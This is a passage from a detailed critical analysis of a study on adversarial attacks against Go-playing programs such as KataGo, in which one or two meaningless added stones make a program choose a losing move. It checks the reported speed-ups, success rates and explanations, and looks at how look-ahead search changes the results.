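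Unlike the filter in the value attack, this check can need a new examiner search, but the program can reuse the result. If 50 pairs all make KataGo switch from E1 to E11, as in the earlier example, the examiner evaluates E11 on the original board only once. Pairs that leave KataGo's choice at E1 need no new search, because the program has already established that E1 is a good move on that board.

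The examiner then checks the other conditions on the altered board for each remaining pair. These checks take several searches per pair, but few pairs reach this stage.

### Checking the reported speed-up

Lan and colleagues compare their method with a brute-force search in which the examiner evaluates every altered position that the target evaluates. They give the speed-up as approximately

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{n_{\text{target}} \times 800}{n_{\text{target}} + n_{\text{examiner}} \times 800}$$

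where $n_{\text{target}}$ and $n_{\text{examiner}}$ are the numbers of positions that the target and the examiner evaluate.

The largest speed-up was for the policy attack on KataGo's bare network at a threshold of 0.7. The search used an average of 231,895 target calls and 707 examiner calls per game. Each examiner call takes 800 evaluations, so brute force would need 231,895 × 800 ≈ 185.5 million. The search needed 231,895 + 707 × 800 = 797,495, which made it about 232 times faster and matches the published figure. At the speed given in the forum post, the search takes about two minutes per game instead of eight hours.

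The speed-up was above 100 in 11 of the 16 combinations of program, attack and threshold. It was lowest, at 14 and 15, for the value attack on CGI, one of the four Go programs tested. CGI's value network failed so quickly that the search needed only about 40 target calls and two examiner calls per game, so there was little work to save.

The formula measures only the benefit of rejecting candidates early. The brute-force search in the comparison starts from the same lists of meaningless moves, so the speed-up doesn't include whatever the backward search saves. The published counts also seem to leave out the calls needed to make the lists. To produce the lists for one position, the examiner must find the best move and make a quick estimate for every candidate stone, which takes far more than the two calls reported for CGI.

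The saving is much smaller when the target uses tree search. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with different numbers of simulations on AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, with a threshold of 0.5. In the value attack on the bare network, the examiner made 41 calls for 1,016 target calls, or 4%. The share rose to 52% with five simulations and 56% with 50, where the examiner made 42,974 calls for 76,426 target calls. Adjusting the formula for a target that needs 50 evaluations per position gives a speed-up of about 1.6.

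They don't explain this jump. Five simulations are unlikely to raise the share of altered positions that look like serious errors from a few per cent, without search, to half. The program may have filtered candidates or counted its calls differently when the target used search. The attack on KataGo with 50 simulations took about 38 million evaluations per game, which would take over an hour and a half at the speed given in the forum post. Lan and colleagues say they tested search on only this collection of games because search is so much slower than the bare network.

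### What would three or four stones cost?

Lan and colleagues tested at most two added stones. A third stone would make the number of added moves odd, so the attacker would also have to add a pass to return the turn to the same player, making four moves in total. Adding four stones, two of each colour, would also take four moves but need no pass.

The table is based on an assumed 300 positions, with 45 meaningless moves per colour at each, and counts each set of stones once, regardless of order. The times are calculated for a search that tries every candidate without success against a bare network. The calculation uses the speed in the forum post and the same share of examiner calls as in the attack with the 232-fold speed-up.

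| Added stones | Added moves | Candidates per position | Candidates per game | Estimated time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 90 | 27,000 | 15 seconds |
| One of each colour | 2 | 2,025 | 600,000 | 5 minutes |
| Two of one colour, one of the other | 4 | 89,100 | 27 million | 4 hours |
| Two of each colour | 4 | 980,100 | 290 million | 2 days |

A third stone multiplies the work by about 44, and a fourth by another 11. The real lists vary in length. The figure of 600,000 also comes from fewer than 300 positions per game, because it excludes positions that were too hard to judge. If only 200 positions remained, each would have about 55 meaningless moves per colour, and the three-stone total would rise to about 33 million.

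Counting move order would increase the totals further, because adding the same two black stones in the opposite order could produce a different answer. But more stones can affect one another in more ways, so a larger share of the combinations would probably fail the equivalence test.

An attacker could avoid most of the computation by choosing stones one at a time, for example by keeping the stone that changes the target's estimate the most and then searching for a second to add to it. This would take only a few hundred evaluations per position, even for four stones, but it would miss combinations in which no single stone has much effect.

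## How much more often do two added stones succeed than one?

In about six in ten games where no single added stone fooled a program, a pair of added stones did. Lan and colleagues measured this on the networks of four Go programs, without search.

### The programs and the games

The four programs were KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. Leela Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open version of AlphaZero. CGI comes from a Taiwanese group that includes two of the study's co-authors, Ti-Rong Wu and I-Chen Wu. KataGo is by far the strongest, Leela Zero comes second, and ELF OpenGo and CGI are about equal.

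Even the weaker programs play extremely well with search. Wang and colleagues note that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They also estimate that, without search, the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played about as well as a top-100 European player.

All the results below describe programs from 2022 or earlier, and the success rates may not hold for KataGo's newer networks. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on hand-written positions based on cyclic attacks, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. In those attacks, an opponent lures the program into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The networks also differ in design. Lan and colleagues' examiner used a 40-block network, whereas *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, uses a newer 18-block design as its Go opponent.

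The main experiment used 99 games from five sources:

- 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself during training
- 20 games between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program
- 20 games between AlphaGo Master and human champions
- 20 games from the finals of the LG Cup, an international professional tournament, from 2001 to 2020
- 20 games from the finals of the Asian TV Cup over the same years, in which players had much less time to think

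There are only 19 self-play games because Lan and colleagues dropped the first one, in which both players moved at random. They later added a sixth set of games, from the online Go server Fox, to represent amateurs, but the main results don't include it.

### Success rates for one and two stones

Each cell in the table gives the one-step success rate followed by the two-step rate. The column headings give the threshold, the smallest error that counts as a success.

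| Program | Value, 0.5 | Value, 0.7 | Policy, 0.5 | Policy, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% → 100% | 86% → 94% | 70% → 92% | 55% → 82% |
| Leela Zero | 90% → 98% | 70% → 84% | 92% → 97% | 75% → 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% → 100% | 65% → 87% | 93% → 97% | 77% → 88% |
| CGI | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 87% → 96% | 75% → 89% |

The two-step success rate includes every game in which one stone was enough, so it can't be lower than the one-step rate. It also doesn't show how often two stones would work in those games.

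With two stones, the success rates range from 92% to 100% at a threshold of 0.5, and from 82% to 100% at 0.7. Lan and colleagues describe these rates as consistently above 90%, which is true only at the lower threshold. At 0.7, five of the eight rates are below 90%.

These rates are the share of games in which the attack succeeded at least once. The attacker has hundreds of thousands of chances per game, so a high rate doesn't mean that a network usually fails when someone adds two harmless stones. The policy attack on KataGo at 0.7 tried about 23 million altered positions over the 99 games and produced 81 successes, or roughly one for every 280,000 positions. KataGo's network avoided a qualifying blunder on nearly all the rest.

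This average depends on which positions the search covers. The search works backwards from the end of the game, where few decisions still matter, so KataGo had little opportunity to blunder in many of those positions. The average could be higher in the middle of a game.

### What the second stone adds

For KataGo's policy at 0.7, the rate rises from 55% to 82%, a gain of 27 percentage points. One stone had failed in the other 45% of games, and those were the only ones the second stone could add. It succeeded in 27 of every 45, or 60%:

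$$\frac{82 - 55}{100 - 55} = \frac{27}{45} = 60\%$$

The next table shows the same calculation for the other combinations, except the value attack at 0.5, where one stone failed in at most 10 games for any program. With 99 games, one percentage point is almost exactly one game, so the counts are accurate to within a game or so.

| Program | Value, 0.7 | Policy, 0.5 | Policy, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
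| KataGo | 8 of 14 (57%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Leela Zero | 14 of 30 (47%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| ELF OpenGo | 22 of 35 (63%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| CGI | None left | 9 of 13 (69%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |

When one stone failed at 0.7, adding a second succeeded more often against Leela Zero's policy (72%) than against KataGo's (60%). The raw gain can be misleading because it is smaller for Leela Zero (18 points, compared with 27 for KataGo), which had far fewer games where one stone had failed.

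Leela Zero's value network has the lowest share in the table. Its success rate rises from 70% to 84%, so the second stone worked in 14 of the 30 remaining games, or 47%. The difference from the 60% for KataGo's policy could easily be chance, because the samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 30% to 64% for Leela Zero's value network and from about 45% to 73% for KataGo's policy.

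Two added stones seem to succeed more often mainly because there are so many pairs to try, rather than because a pair confuses the network more than a single stone does. Using the earlier estimate of 27,000 single-stone alterations per game, the attack on KataGo's policy at 0.7 tried at most 2.7 million single stones in all, and 54 of them worked, or at least one in 50,000. The other 20 million or so attempts were pairs, and 27 of them worked, or about one in 750,000. Each pair was therefore at least 15 times less likely to succeed than each single stone, but the attacker had about 22 times as many pairs as single stones to try in a game.

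The comparison is biased against pairs, because the program tries them only in games where no single added stone succeeded. In an average game, a pair might do as well as a single stone or better. Testing pairs on all 99 games would settle this, but it would take much more computation.

The results also show that games differ a lot in how vulnerable they are. Suppose every alteration had the same small, independent chance of success. A 55% success rate from 27,000 single stones would then mean an average of 0.8 successes per game. With 22 times as many attempts, the average would be almost 18, and the attack would succeed in practically every game. It failed in 18% of them. The attempts are far from independent, since thousands of pairs share a position and many share a stone. Some games also seem to offer very few positions where a blunder is possible.

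### Almost complete reversals

Lan and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 for KataGo to test whether the attack could cause larger errors. With up to two stones, the value attack still succeeded in 62% of games and the policy attack in 48%.

At a threshold of 0.9, a policy attack can use only positions where the player to move has at least a 90% chance of winning, and KataGo's move must reduce that chance to 10% or less. In about half the games, adding one or two stones that the examiner considered meaningless made KataGo's network choose a move that turned a nearly certain win into a nearly certain loss. As the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the success rate of two-step attacks on KataGo falls from 92% to 82% to 48% for policy attacks, and from 100% to 94% to 62% for value attacks.

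Part of that fall happens because a higher threshold rules out more of the original positions before the attacker adds anything. The rates don't show how much of the fall comes from this and how much from the network making fewer extreme mistakes.

### Allowing stones outside settled territory

Lan and colleagues used four of the five sources in their test without the territory rule. They ran this test on KataGo's bare network at a threshold of 0.7. The table shows the results of the policy attack.

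| Source | One stone, with the rule | One stone, without it | Two stones, with the rule | Two stones, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero self-play | 68% | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| AlphaGo Zero v. AlphaGo Master | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| LG Cup | 45% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Asian TV Cup | 50% | 75% | 85% | 100% |

About nine of the 79 games survived both attacks with the rule, and none survived without it. KataGo's policy therefore had a weak point in every game, but the rule had prevented the attacker from using some of them. Removing the rule had much less effect on the value attack. Its one-step success rate rose by about five points on each source, which is one game in 20, and its two-step rate didn't change, since it was already at least 95%.

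The perfect score comes from a test that left out AlphaGo Master's games against human champions, which turned out to be the hardest to attack. The extra successes are also weaker evidence of an obvious mistake, because they use stones that are harder for an amateur to check.

The figures with the rule also seem to come from a different run than the main results. For the policy attack on LG Cup games, KataGo alone evaluated an average of 295,151 positions per game in this run. That is more than all four programs together evaluated in the main experiment, where they averaged 52,055 each, or 208,220 in total. The comparison within this table is still useful, but its rates for individual sources may not match those in the main experiment.

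### Do stronger programs resist better?

The policy of KataGo, the strongest program, was the hardest to attack. At the 0.7 threshold, adding one stone made KataGo choose a losing move in 55% of games, compared with 75% to 77% for the other three programs. Two-step attacks also succeeded least often against KataGo at both thresholds.

Lan and colleagues conclude that stronger programs have more robust policies, with Leela Zero ahead of ELF OpenGo and CGI. The attack success rates don't support this part of the ranking. At 0.7, Leela Zero has the highest two-step rate, 93%, although it is the second-strongest program. At 0.5, CGI resists both one-stone and two-stone attacks slightly better than Leela Zero.

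The ranking fits better if difficulty means the number of positions the search had to try. At 0.7, that was 231,895 per game for KataGo, 36,438 for Leela Zero, 31,258 for ELF OpenGo and 24,915 for CGI. KataGo required more than six times as many as any other program. The other three were much closer together, and at 0.5 they all fell between 16,000 and 18,000. The safest conclusion is that KataGo's policy was more robust than the others, and that the experiment doesn't support a reliable ranking of the other three.

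Stronger programs' value networks were not consistently harder to fool. At 0.7, the two-step attack succeeded in 94% of games against KataGo, compared with 87% for ELF OpenGo and 84% for Leela Zero, which are both weaker programs. ELF OpenGo and CGI play about equally well, but a single added stone fooled ELF OpenGo's value network in 65% of games and CGI's in all of them.

CGI also failed after fewer evaluations than there are ways to add one stone to a single position, so the search usually succeeded at the first position it tried. That position was close to the end of the game, where the winner should be easy to see. The added pass, rather than the stone, may have caused the failure.

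A program can play well even when its value network is often wrong. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) showed this for much smaller games in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, which has few enough positions to check every one against the correct result. The program soon played perfectly, but its value network still made many large errors. In some positions it predicted an almost certain loss even though the player to move could win and the policy chose the winning move. The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

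Grupen and colleagues trace the mismatch to AlphaZero's training, which rewards an accurate policy and an accurate value separately and never requires the two to agree. Search can hide the bad estimates because the program may still choose the right move. Grupen and colleagues suggest that the mismatch causes the failures Lan and colleagues found. This is plausible because strong players rarely waste moves in settled territory, so the altered positions are unlike most positions in training. But their evidence comes from noughts and crosses, a four-by-four version of it and Connect Four, and their explanation doesn't show why CGI did so much worse than ELF OpenGo.

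Lan and colleagues also say that the policy is generally harder to attack than the value. That is true for KataGo, CGI and the average of the four programs, but not for Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo at a threshold of 0.7. Two stones fooled Leela Zero's policy in 93% of games and its value in 84%. For ELF OpenGo, the rates were 88% for the policy and 87% for the value.

### Do some games resist better?

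The next table compares the sources at a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the four programs. Each cell again gives the one-step rate, then the two-step rate.

| Source | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero self-play | 78% → 89% | 57% → 82% |
| AlphaGo Zero v. AlphaGo Master | 90% → 95% | 84% → 94% |
| AlphaGo Master v. human champions | 60% → 81% | 51% → 80% |
| LG Cup | 85% → 95% | 84% → 96% |
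| Asian TV Cup | 88% → 95% | 75% → 88% |
| Fox (amateurs) | 83% → 94% | 75% → 87% |

Lan and colleagues added the Fox games to test whether weaker players' games are harder to attack, since people find those games easier to understand. They found no such effect, and the success rates on the Fox games are close to those on the Asian TV Cup games, which were played by professionals. The attack worked on games between programs, between professionals and between amateurs, so the weakness isn't limited to one style of play.

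AlphaGo Master's games against human champions have the lowest rates in every column. Master won all 60 games, which Lan and colleagues suggest is the reason. When one player is much stronger, the winner may be so obvious that the value network can easily recognise it. The stronger player may also be so far ahead that even a bad move doesn't lose the game.

To illustrate the second effect, suppose a strange move loses Black a group worth 20 points. If Black was five points ahead, Black is now 15 behind, and Black's chance of winning might fall from 85% to 5%. If Black was 50 points ahead, Black still leads by 30, and the chance barely changes. The network has made the same mistake in both games, but only the first counts as a successful attack. White's turns don't help the attacker in the second game either, because White is already losing.

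To test the idea, Lan and colleagues generated new games between two versions of KataGo. The stronger player used a 40-block network and 800 simulations per move. The weaker player used a 20-block network and 5, 25, 100, 400 or 1,600 simulations per move, with 20 games for each setting. They then attacked KataGo's bare network on these games at a threshold of 0.7.

When the weaker player had only five simulations, both the policy and the value were hard to attack, and the one-step policy attack failed in all 20 games. All the attacks succeeded more often as the weaker player received more simulations. The attacks targeted the same network throughout, so the change must come from the games. This supports the main claim that a large difference in strength makes adversarial states harder to find.

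It doesn't show how much each of the two proposed effects contributes. A weaker player also changes more than the size of the lead, for example by producing unusual positions. A more direct test would group positions by the size of the lead and compare success rates.

*PGD* (2022), which introduces a large collection of professional games, offers some outside support for the effect on the value. It notes that the win rates from ELF OpenGo and early versions of Leela Zero swing sharply when the two sides are close. If a network's estimate moves a lot in close games, added stones should more easily change it enough for an attack to succeed there. However, the observation comes from ordinary games, without added stones.

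Unequal strength can't explain all the differences between the sources. The two players in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games are identical, yet the policy attack's two-step rate there was 82%, almost as low as the 80% on Master's games against humans. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master in 89 of their 100 games, according to Silver and colleagues, but the games between them were among the easiest to attack. The hypothesis may apply only to very large differences in strength, such as between a strong program and either a human or a player with five simulations.

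With about 20 games per source, some of the pattern may also be chance, since a single game changes one program's rate by about five percentage points. Averaging over four programs helps less than it seems to, because all four faced the same games, and an unusually one-sided game could lower the rate for all of them. The order of the sources also varies between programs. In the separate run with the territory rule, one stone fooled KataGo's policy more often on self-play games (68%) than on LG Cup games (45%). In the main experiment, the average over the four programs had the opposite order, with 57% on self-play games and 84% on LG Cup games.

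## Why do irrelevant stones change the move, and does look-ahead search correct it?

Lan and colleagues studied the blunders their policy attack produced and concluded that the programs often fail because they rely too heavily on the last move played. An added stone becomes the latest entry in the record of recent moves and pushes the opponent's real last move further back.

### How an added stone displaces the last move

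AlphaGo Zero's network receives the last move only indirectly, as a stone that appears in the newest grid but not in the one before. Wu's KataGo gives its network the last five moves directly, with a separate grid marking the point of each move and five more inputs showing which of those moves were passes.

In the E1 example, White's last real move was E3, two points above E1. The table shows KataGo's record before and after the attacker adds a stone of each colour.

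| Place in the record | Original position | Altered position |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | White E3 | White's added stone |
| Second | Black's previous move | Black's added stone |
| Third | White's move before that | White E3 |
| Fourth | An older black move | Black's previous move |
| Fifth | An older white move | White's move before that |

The two oldest moves drop out of the record. This also happens in a one-step attack, because the pass takes up a place too.

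Lan and colleagues found that if the record shows E3 as the last move, even KataGo's bare network chooses E1. The two stones stay on the board and only the record differs, so the record must have caused the mistake, at least in this one position.

### Why a network comes to rely on recent moves

The record of recent moves is useful in ordinary play. A reply in Hoffmann's forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* (2025) quotes Wu's explanation of why. During self-play, a search much stronger than the network alone chose each recent move, so those moves are evidence about what the search found. The network learns to predict the best next move on the assumption that the previous ones were good.

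Wu illustrates this with a hallway that has a good lever at one end and a bad lever at the other. The network can't identify the good lever, but a search can by simulating both. From the middle of the hallway, either direction could be right, but if a player using search has just stepped left, the good lever is probably on the left and the next step should also be left. A network that has learned this keeps the search from examining paths that go back and forth.

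The assumption that recent moves are good is false in many of the lines a search examines, because one side has just blundered. Wu argues that this does little harm, since accuracy matters most along the best line of play, where the recent moves are good. That argument does not hold for an altered position, because the wasted moves come before the search begins and so are in the record at the start of every line, including the best one.

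The record can have a large effect on a chess program. In *How Leela uses history planes*, Cooke (2018) gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, the same position with and without its recent moves. Black's previous move had protected a square that a black bishop could move to. The bishop move had a prior of 19.3% with the record and 0.31% without it. A different previous move that also protected the square gave similar figures, 18.4% and 0.74%. When the previous move didn't protect the square, the prior was close to zero either way. Cooke attributes this to the network using the record to find squares that have just gained support.

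One reply to Cooke pointed out that Leela had always trained with a record of moves, so leaving it out puts the network at an unfair disadvantage. The attack on Go programs differs because it supplies a complete record, in which two moves are strange.

### Testing the explanation with a reordered record

If the network depends too much on the last move, showing it the same board with a different last move should help. Lan and colleagues built a more robust policy on this idea. They reorder the end of the game to get a second version of the position, *s̄*, and average the network's two answers:

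$$p_r(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a \mid s) + p(a \mid \bar{s})}{2}$$

Only the last four moves change places. The game record has them in the order $a_{t-3}, a_{t-2}, a_{t-1}, a_t$, and the printed formula for *s̄* puts them in this order:

$$a_{t-1},\; a_t,\; a_{t-2},\; a_{t-3}$$

In an altered position, $a_{t-1}$ and $a_t$ are the added moves and $a_{t-2}$ is the opponent's real last move. Lan and colleagues give the same order in their preprint and in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but that order can't be right as printed. If Black is to move, $a_t$ and $a_{t-2}$ are both White's, so White would play twice in a row. The list would also end with a black move, which should make it White's turn.

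Swapping the last two moves solves both problems. The order $a_{t-1}, a_t, a_{t-3}, a_{t-2}$ alternates between the players and puts the real last move (E3 in the example) back at the end. This is probably the intended order, although the text doesn't make clear which order the program used.

They tested the averaged policy on KataGo's bare network, using the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games and a threshold of 0.5. The attack's success rate fell from 84% (16 games) to 58% (11 games) with one added stone, and from 100% (19 games) to 89% (17 games) with two. The averaged policy needs only two network evaluations per move, yet it resisted the attack better than KataGo did with 25 simulations.

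### How much the test supports the explanation

The improvement fits the explanation, but part of it may occur because averaging two answers can cancel some errors however the inputs differ. Lan and colleagues don't report a control for this, such as averaging the network's answers for the board and its mirror image, which leaves the last move in place. The sample is also small. If five games changed, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16.

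The attack still succeeded in most games, but that doesn't refute the explanation either, because averaging the network's outputs for the two records can favor the wrong move even when the reordered record alone gives the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives E11 90% and E1 1% with the original record, and E11 20% and E1 60% with the reordered one. E11 then averages 55% and E1 30.5%, so KataGo still plays E11. Using only the output for the reordered record would have been a better test.

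The success rate is also a coarse measure because it counts games rather than positions. The averaged policy could have removed most of the adversarial states in a game without changing that game's result.

Other results show more clearly that displacing the last move isn't the whole cause. The one-step and two-step attacks both push the last move back two places, yet adding two stones often succeeds in games where no single added stone does. The extra successes must depend on which moves replaced the last move, or on the stones themselves. Every altered position also displaces the last move, but the policy attack on KataGo at a threshold of 0.7 succeeded only about once in 280,000 attempts.

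If Lan and colleagues are right about displacement, their successful attacks should be concentrated in positions where the best move answers the opponent's last move and failing to play it loses the game. They could check this by counting how often the correct move is close to the real last move, but they give only the E3 example. They also apply this account only to the policy, so it doesn't explain why the value network fails.

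### How a low prior keeps the search from finding the right move

Look-ahead can correct the network's first choice only if the search examines the right move. The rule Wu published for KataGo lets us estimate how low the prior of a move like E1 has to be for 50 simulations to miss it.

AlphaGo Zero's search gives an untried move a value of 0. KataGo's search instead starts from *V*, the average value found so far for the whole position, and subtracts a small penalty:

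$$\text{score of an untried move} = V - 0.2\sqrt{P_{\text{tried}}} + 1.1 \cdot P \cdot \sqrt{N}$$

Here *P* is the move's prior, $P_{\text{tried}}$ is the total prior of the moves already tried, and *N* is the number of visits to all moves so far. Suppose a wrong move has a prior of 0.9 and has received every visit. Its average value is then almost the same as *V*, so the two cancel out, and the search tries another move only when

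$$1.1 \cdot P \cdot \sqrt{N} > 0.2\sqrt{0.9} + 1.1 \cdot 0.9 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N}$$

The table gives the lowest prior that earns a move at least one visit.

| Simulations | Lowest prior for one visit |
|---|---|
| 25 | 7% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 800 | 0.7% |

In this example, 50 simulations never examine a move with a prior below about 4%. If the search finds that its top-rated move is bad, this barely helps, because the average for the whole position also falls and lowers the estimate for every untried move. These figures use Wu's published constants, and Lan and colleagues may have run KataGo with different settings.

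One visit is rarely enough to change the program's choice. If the search plays the most-visited move, the right move has to receive its first visit by about the 26th of 50 simulations and nearly every visit after that, which requires a prior of about 7%. Wu also observed that a good move may get a poor first evaluation, which stops the search from returning to it. KataGo's training therefore adds random noise to the priors in some searches and forces extra simulations on moves that the search has tried, but not in searches that aim for maximum strength.

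A low prior can make the search miss the opponent's best reply in the same way. In Cooke's chess test, Leela searched about 2,000 positions without the record and then advanced a pawn, which let the black bishop win Leela's queen. With the record, it detected the threat and castled.

Unlike the bare network, search can evaluate deeper positions from an ordinary record. Each move in a line of play pushes the added moves further back, and after five moves KataGo's record no longer contains them. But the priors for the first move never change, so they still steer the search away from E1.

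### KataGo with 1 to 50 simulations

Lan and colleagues tested how much search helps on the same 19 self-play games, again with a threshold of 0.5. With one simulation, KataGo uses only its network, without look-ahead. The two-stone columns include the games where one stone was enough.

| Simulations | Value, one stone | Value, two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
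| 1 | 19 (100%) | 19 (100%) | 16 (84%) | 19 (100%) |
| 5 | 17 (89%) | 18 (95%) | 19 (100%) | 19 (100%) |
| 10 | 17 (89%) | 18 (95%) | 18 (95%) | 19 (100%) |
| 25 | 16 (84%) | 17 (89%) | 15 (79%) | 19 (100%) |
| 50 | 10 (53%) | 11 (58%) | 4 (21%) | 13 (68%) |

Search made little difference up to 25 simulations. Even at 25, adding two stones could make KataGo choose a losing move in every game. At 50 simulations the attack became much harder, especially with a single stone.

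The second stone also helped the policy attack far more than the value attack at that point. It succeeded in 9 of the 15 games where one stone had failed against the policy, raising the total from 4 games to 13, but in only 1 of the 9 games where one stone had failed against the value.

Lan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from how search computes the value and chooses the move. The value after 50 simulations is an average of about 50 evaluations, so the stones must mislead the network in many positions to change it much. Lowering the prior of one important move may be enough to change the chosen move, and testing thousands of pairs gives the attacker many chances to find stones that do this.

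The rates are imprecise because there were only 19 games, so each game changes a rate by about five percentage points. At 50 simulations, the 95% confidence interval for the policy attack runs from about 9% to 43% with one stone and from 46% to 85% with two. For the two-stone value attack it runs from 36% to 77%, so the experiment can't establish whether KataGo's policy or its value is easier to fool at that setting. The games also come from a single source, and KataGo is the only program Lan and colleagues tested with search on them.

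They report no success rates above 50 simulations, although one of their published examples succeeded against a program using 100. Strong play usually involves much more search, such as the 1,600 simulations per move in Wu's test matches. The success rate would probably keep falling with more search, but the table of priors suggests that some mistakes would remain, because 16 times as many simulations lower the cut-off only from 4% to 0.7%. Some attacks through legal play succeed against far larger searches.

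### Why a little search can do worse than none

Adding one stone made KataGo choose a losing move in 16 games when it used the network without search, and in all 19 when it used five simulations. Lan and colleagues conclude that a small search can't recover from the network's bad outputs. That explains why five simulations might not help, but it doesn't explain why they might make KataGo more vulnerable.

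A likely reason is that a small search lets a few value estimates overrule the policy, and the value was the easier part to fool on these games. Suppose the network gives E1 a prior of 0.6 on the altered board and E11 a prior of 0.3. The bare network would correctly play E1. With five simulations, the search uses one to evaluate the current position and has four left for moves:

1. The search tries E1 first, and the network wrongly evaluates the result as −0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.
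2. It then tries E11, which the network wrongly evaluates as 0.5.
3. E11 now scores about 0.73 and E1 about 0.07, so the last two simulations also go to E11.

E11 finishes with three visits and E1 with one, so KataGo plays E11, the losing move. A longer search would examine White's replies to E11, lower E11's average value and return to E1. These estimates are invented, but the scores follow from Wu's formula.

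Another possibility is that even a small search corrects some of the network's mistakes on the original positions. The attack skips any position that the program already gets wrong, so a better player leaves more positions to attack.

The increase could also be luck, since it amounts to only three games, and chance alone would make three changes all go in the same direction one time in four. The attack tried far fewer positions per game with five simulations (an average of 3,309, compared with 18,347 for the bare network), but this adds little evidence. In the three games where one stone failed against the bare network, the attack went on to try pairs of stones, and those games alone could account for most of the larger average.

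### Is it 58% or 68%?

Lan and colleagues write in their abstract that adding two stones makes KataGo with 50 simulations play a losing move in 58% of the self-play games. In their results table, 58% is the rate for the value attack and 68% is the rate for the policy attack. Only the policy attack tests whether the program plays a losing move, so the figure in the abstract should be 68%, or 13 games instead of 11.

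They may have quoted the lower rate as a minimum for both attacks, since they also describe the success rates at 50 simulations as "over 58%". The mistake makes their result look slightly weaker than it is. The same number appears once more in the paper, as the success rate of one stone against the reordered policy, which uses no search.

### Are the positions simply unfamiliar?

A rival explanation is that such positions almost never arise in self-play, so the network is rarely trained on them. This could explain why the value estimate fails as well as the policy, and it fits the value errors that Grupen and colleagues found in rare positions.

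This explanation also overlaps with the one based on the last move. According to Wu, the network relies on recent moves because they are nearly always good in self-play. A move record with two wasted moves is therefore unfamiliar too. The two explanations differ mainly in whether the board position would cause trouble even without that record.

Programs can fail on unfamiliar boards without an attacker. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, notes that self-play makes a program very good at ordinary games. Yet modern programs all failed on one unusual Go problem, and KataGo's developer decided to train KataGo specifically on that problem. The comparison is loose, because people also find the problem hard, whereas the altered positions should be easy for them.

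*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), a later paper by three of the researchers behind the Go attack, studies how agents handle unfamiliar situations when there is no attacker. The researchers trained 160 agents to control simulated robots. One agent ran a robot successfully, and another took over partway through. The second agent failed if the robot fell. The first agent could nearly always have continued from the state in which it left the robot.

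On a two-legged humanoid robot, agents trained with a common method called PPO failed 81.6% of the time after taking over from other PPO agents. The original agents failed only 3.9% of the time when they continued from the same points themselves. Each agent had learned its own posture for balancing, and the states that different agents visited hardly overlapped. Failure rates depended heavily on the robot's design and were 10% or less on a four-legged robot.

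These agents receive only the robot's current state, not earlier moves, so they can't be relying too much on the last move. Unfamiliar states were enough to make them fail. More varied practice also helped. When agents that used another method, SAC, began some training runs from states they had visited earlier, their failure rate after taking over from other SAC agents fell from 38% to about 6%.

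The comparison with Go is limited because the robot agents don't look ahead and the states they inherited could be very different from their own, whereas the altered Go boards differ from real ones by one or two stones. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh also distinguish the relay problem from adversarial robustness. Some of their agents had trained to withstand small disturbances in their observations but still failed in 63% to 77% of cases on the humanoid.

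The failures also differ in frequency. The PPO agents failed on most of the unfamiliar states, while KataGo's network makes a qualifying blunder on very few of the altered positions, even though nearly all of them contain a wasted move that self-play would rarely produce. Many of those positions offer no chance to blunder, but unfamiliarity alone still doesn't predict which few added stones cause a blunder.

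A direct test would keep the added stones on the board but rewrite the move record so that both players seem to have placed them much earlier. If the network then chooses the right move, the record caused the mistake; if not, the board position did. Lan and colleagues' E3 example comes close to this test for one position, but they don't report the same test for the others.

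## Are the mistakes real, and who can tell?

All the success rates so far depend on the examiner's estimates that an added stone doesn't matter and that the target's new move loses. To check whether people agree, Lan and colleagues showed 100 adversarial states, drawn at random from all their experiments, to three amateur players ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. Kyu grades count down to 1 as a player improves, and dan grades then count up.

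None of the three was a beginner. Wang and colleagues treat a rank of around 17 kyu as novice level, and a 2-kyu player is far stronger. Lan and colleagues write that the mistakes are obvious "even for Go beginners", but they didn't test any beginners.

### What the amateurs confirmed

The players first judged whether the added stones were meaningless. They quickly agreed that they were in 90% of the examples. The other 10% took longer, but the players reached the same conclusion after discussing them together.

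They then judged the moves that the policy attack had produced, this time seeing the original and altered boards with the program's move on each. They recognised every new move by a bare network as one that turned a win into a loss, but only 70% of the new moves when the target used tree search.

According to the abstract, the program plays an obviously inferior move in 90% of examples, but in the body of the paper that figure describes the added stones.

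Lan and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 examples were policy attacks or how many involved search. If the 70% means 7 out of 10, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. They also don't report whether the players judged separately at first, so we can't tell whether the 2-kyu player did as well as the 5-dan player.

The second study left out the value attack, so it didn't test Lan and colleagues' view that people can easily recognise a value error.

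### Two positions that were hard to judge

In one published example, a value attack adds a white stone at J3, which captures a black stone at J2. The capture helps White, but too little to change who wins. The players could confirm this only by carefully counting both sides' territory.

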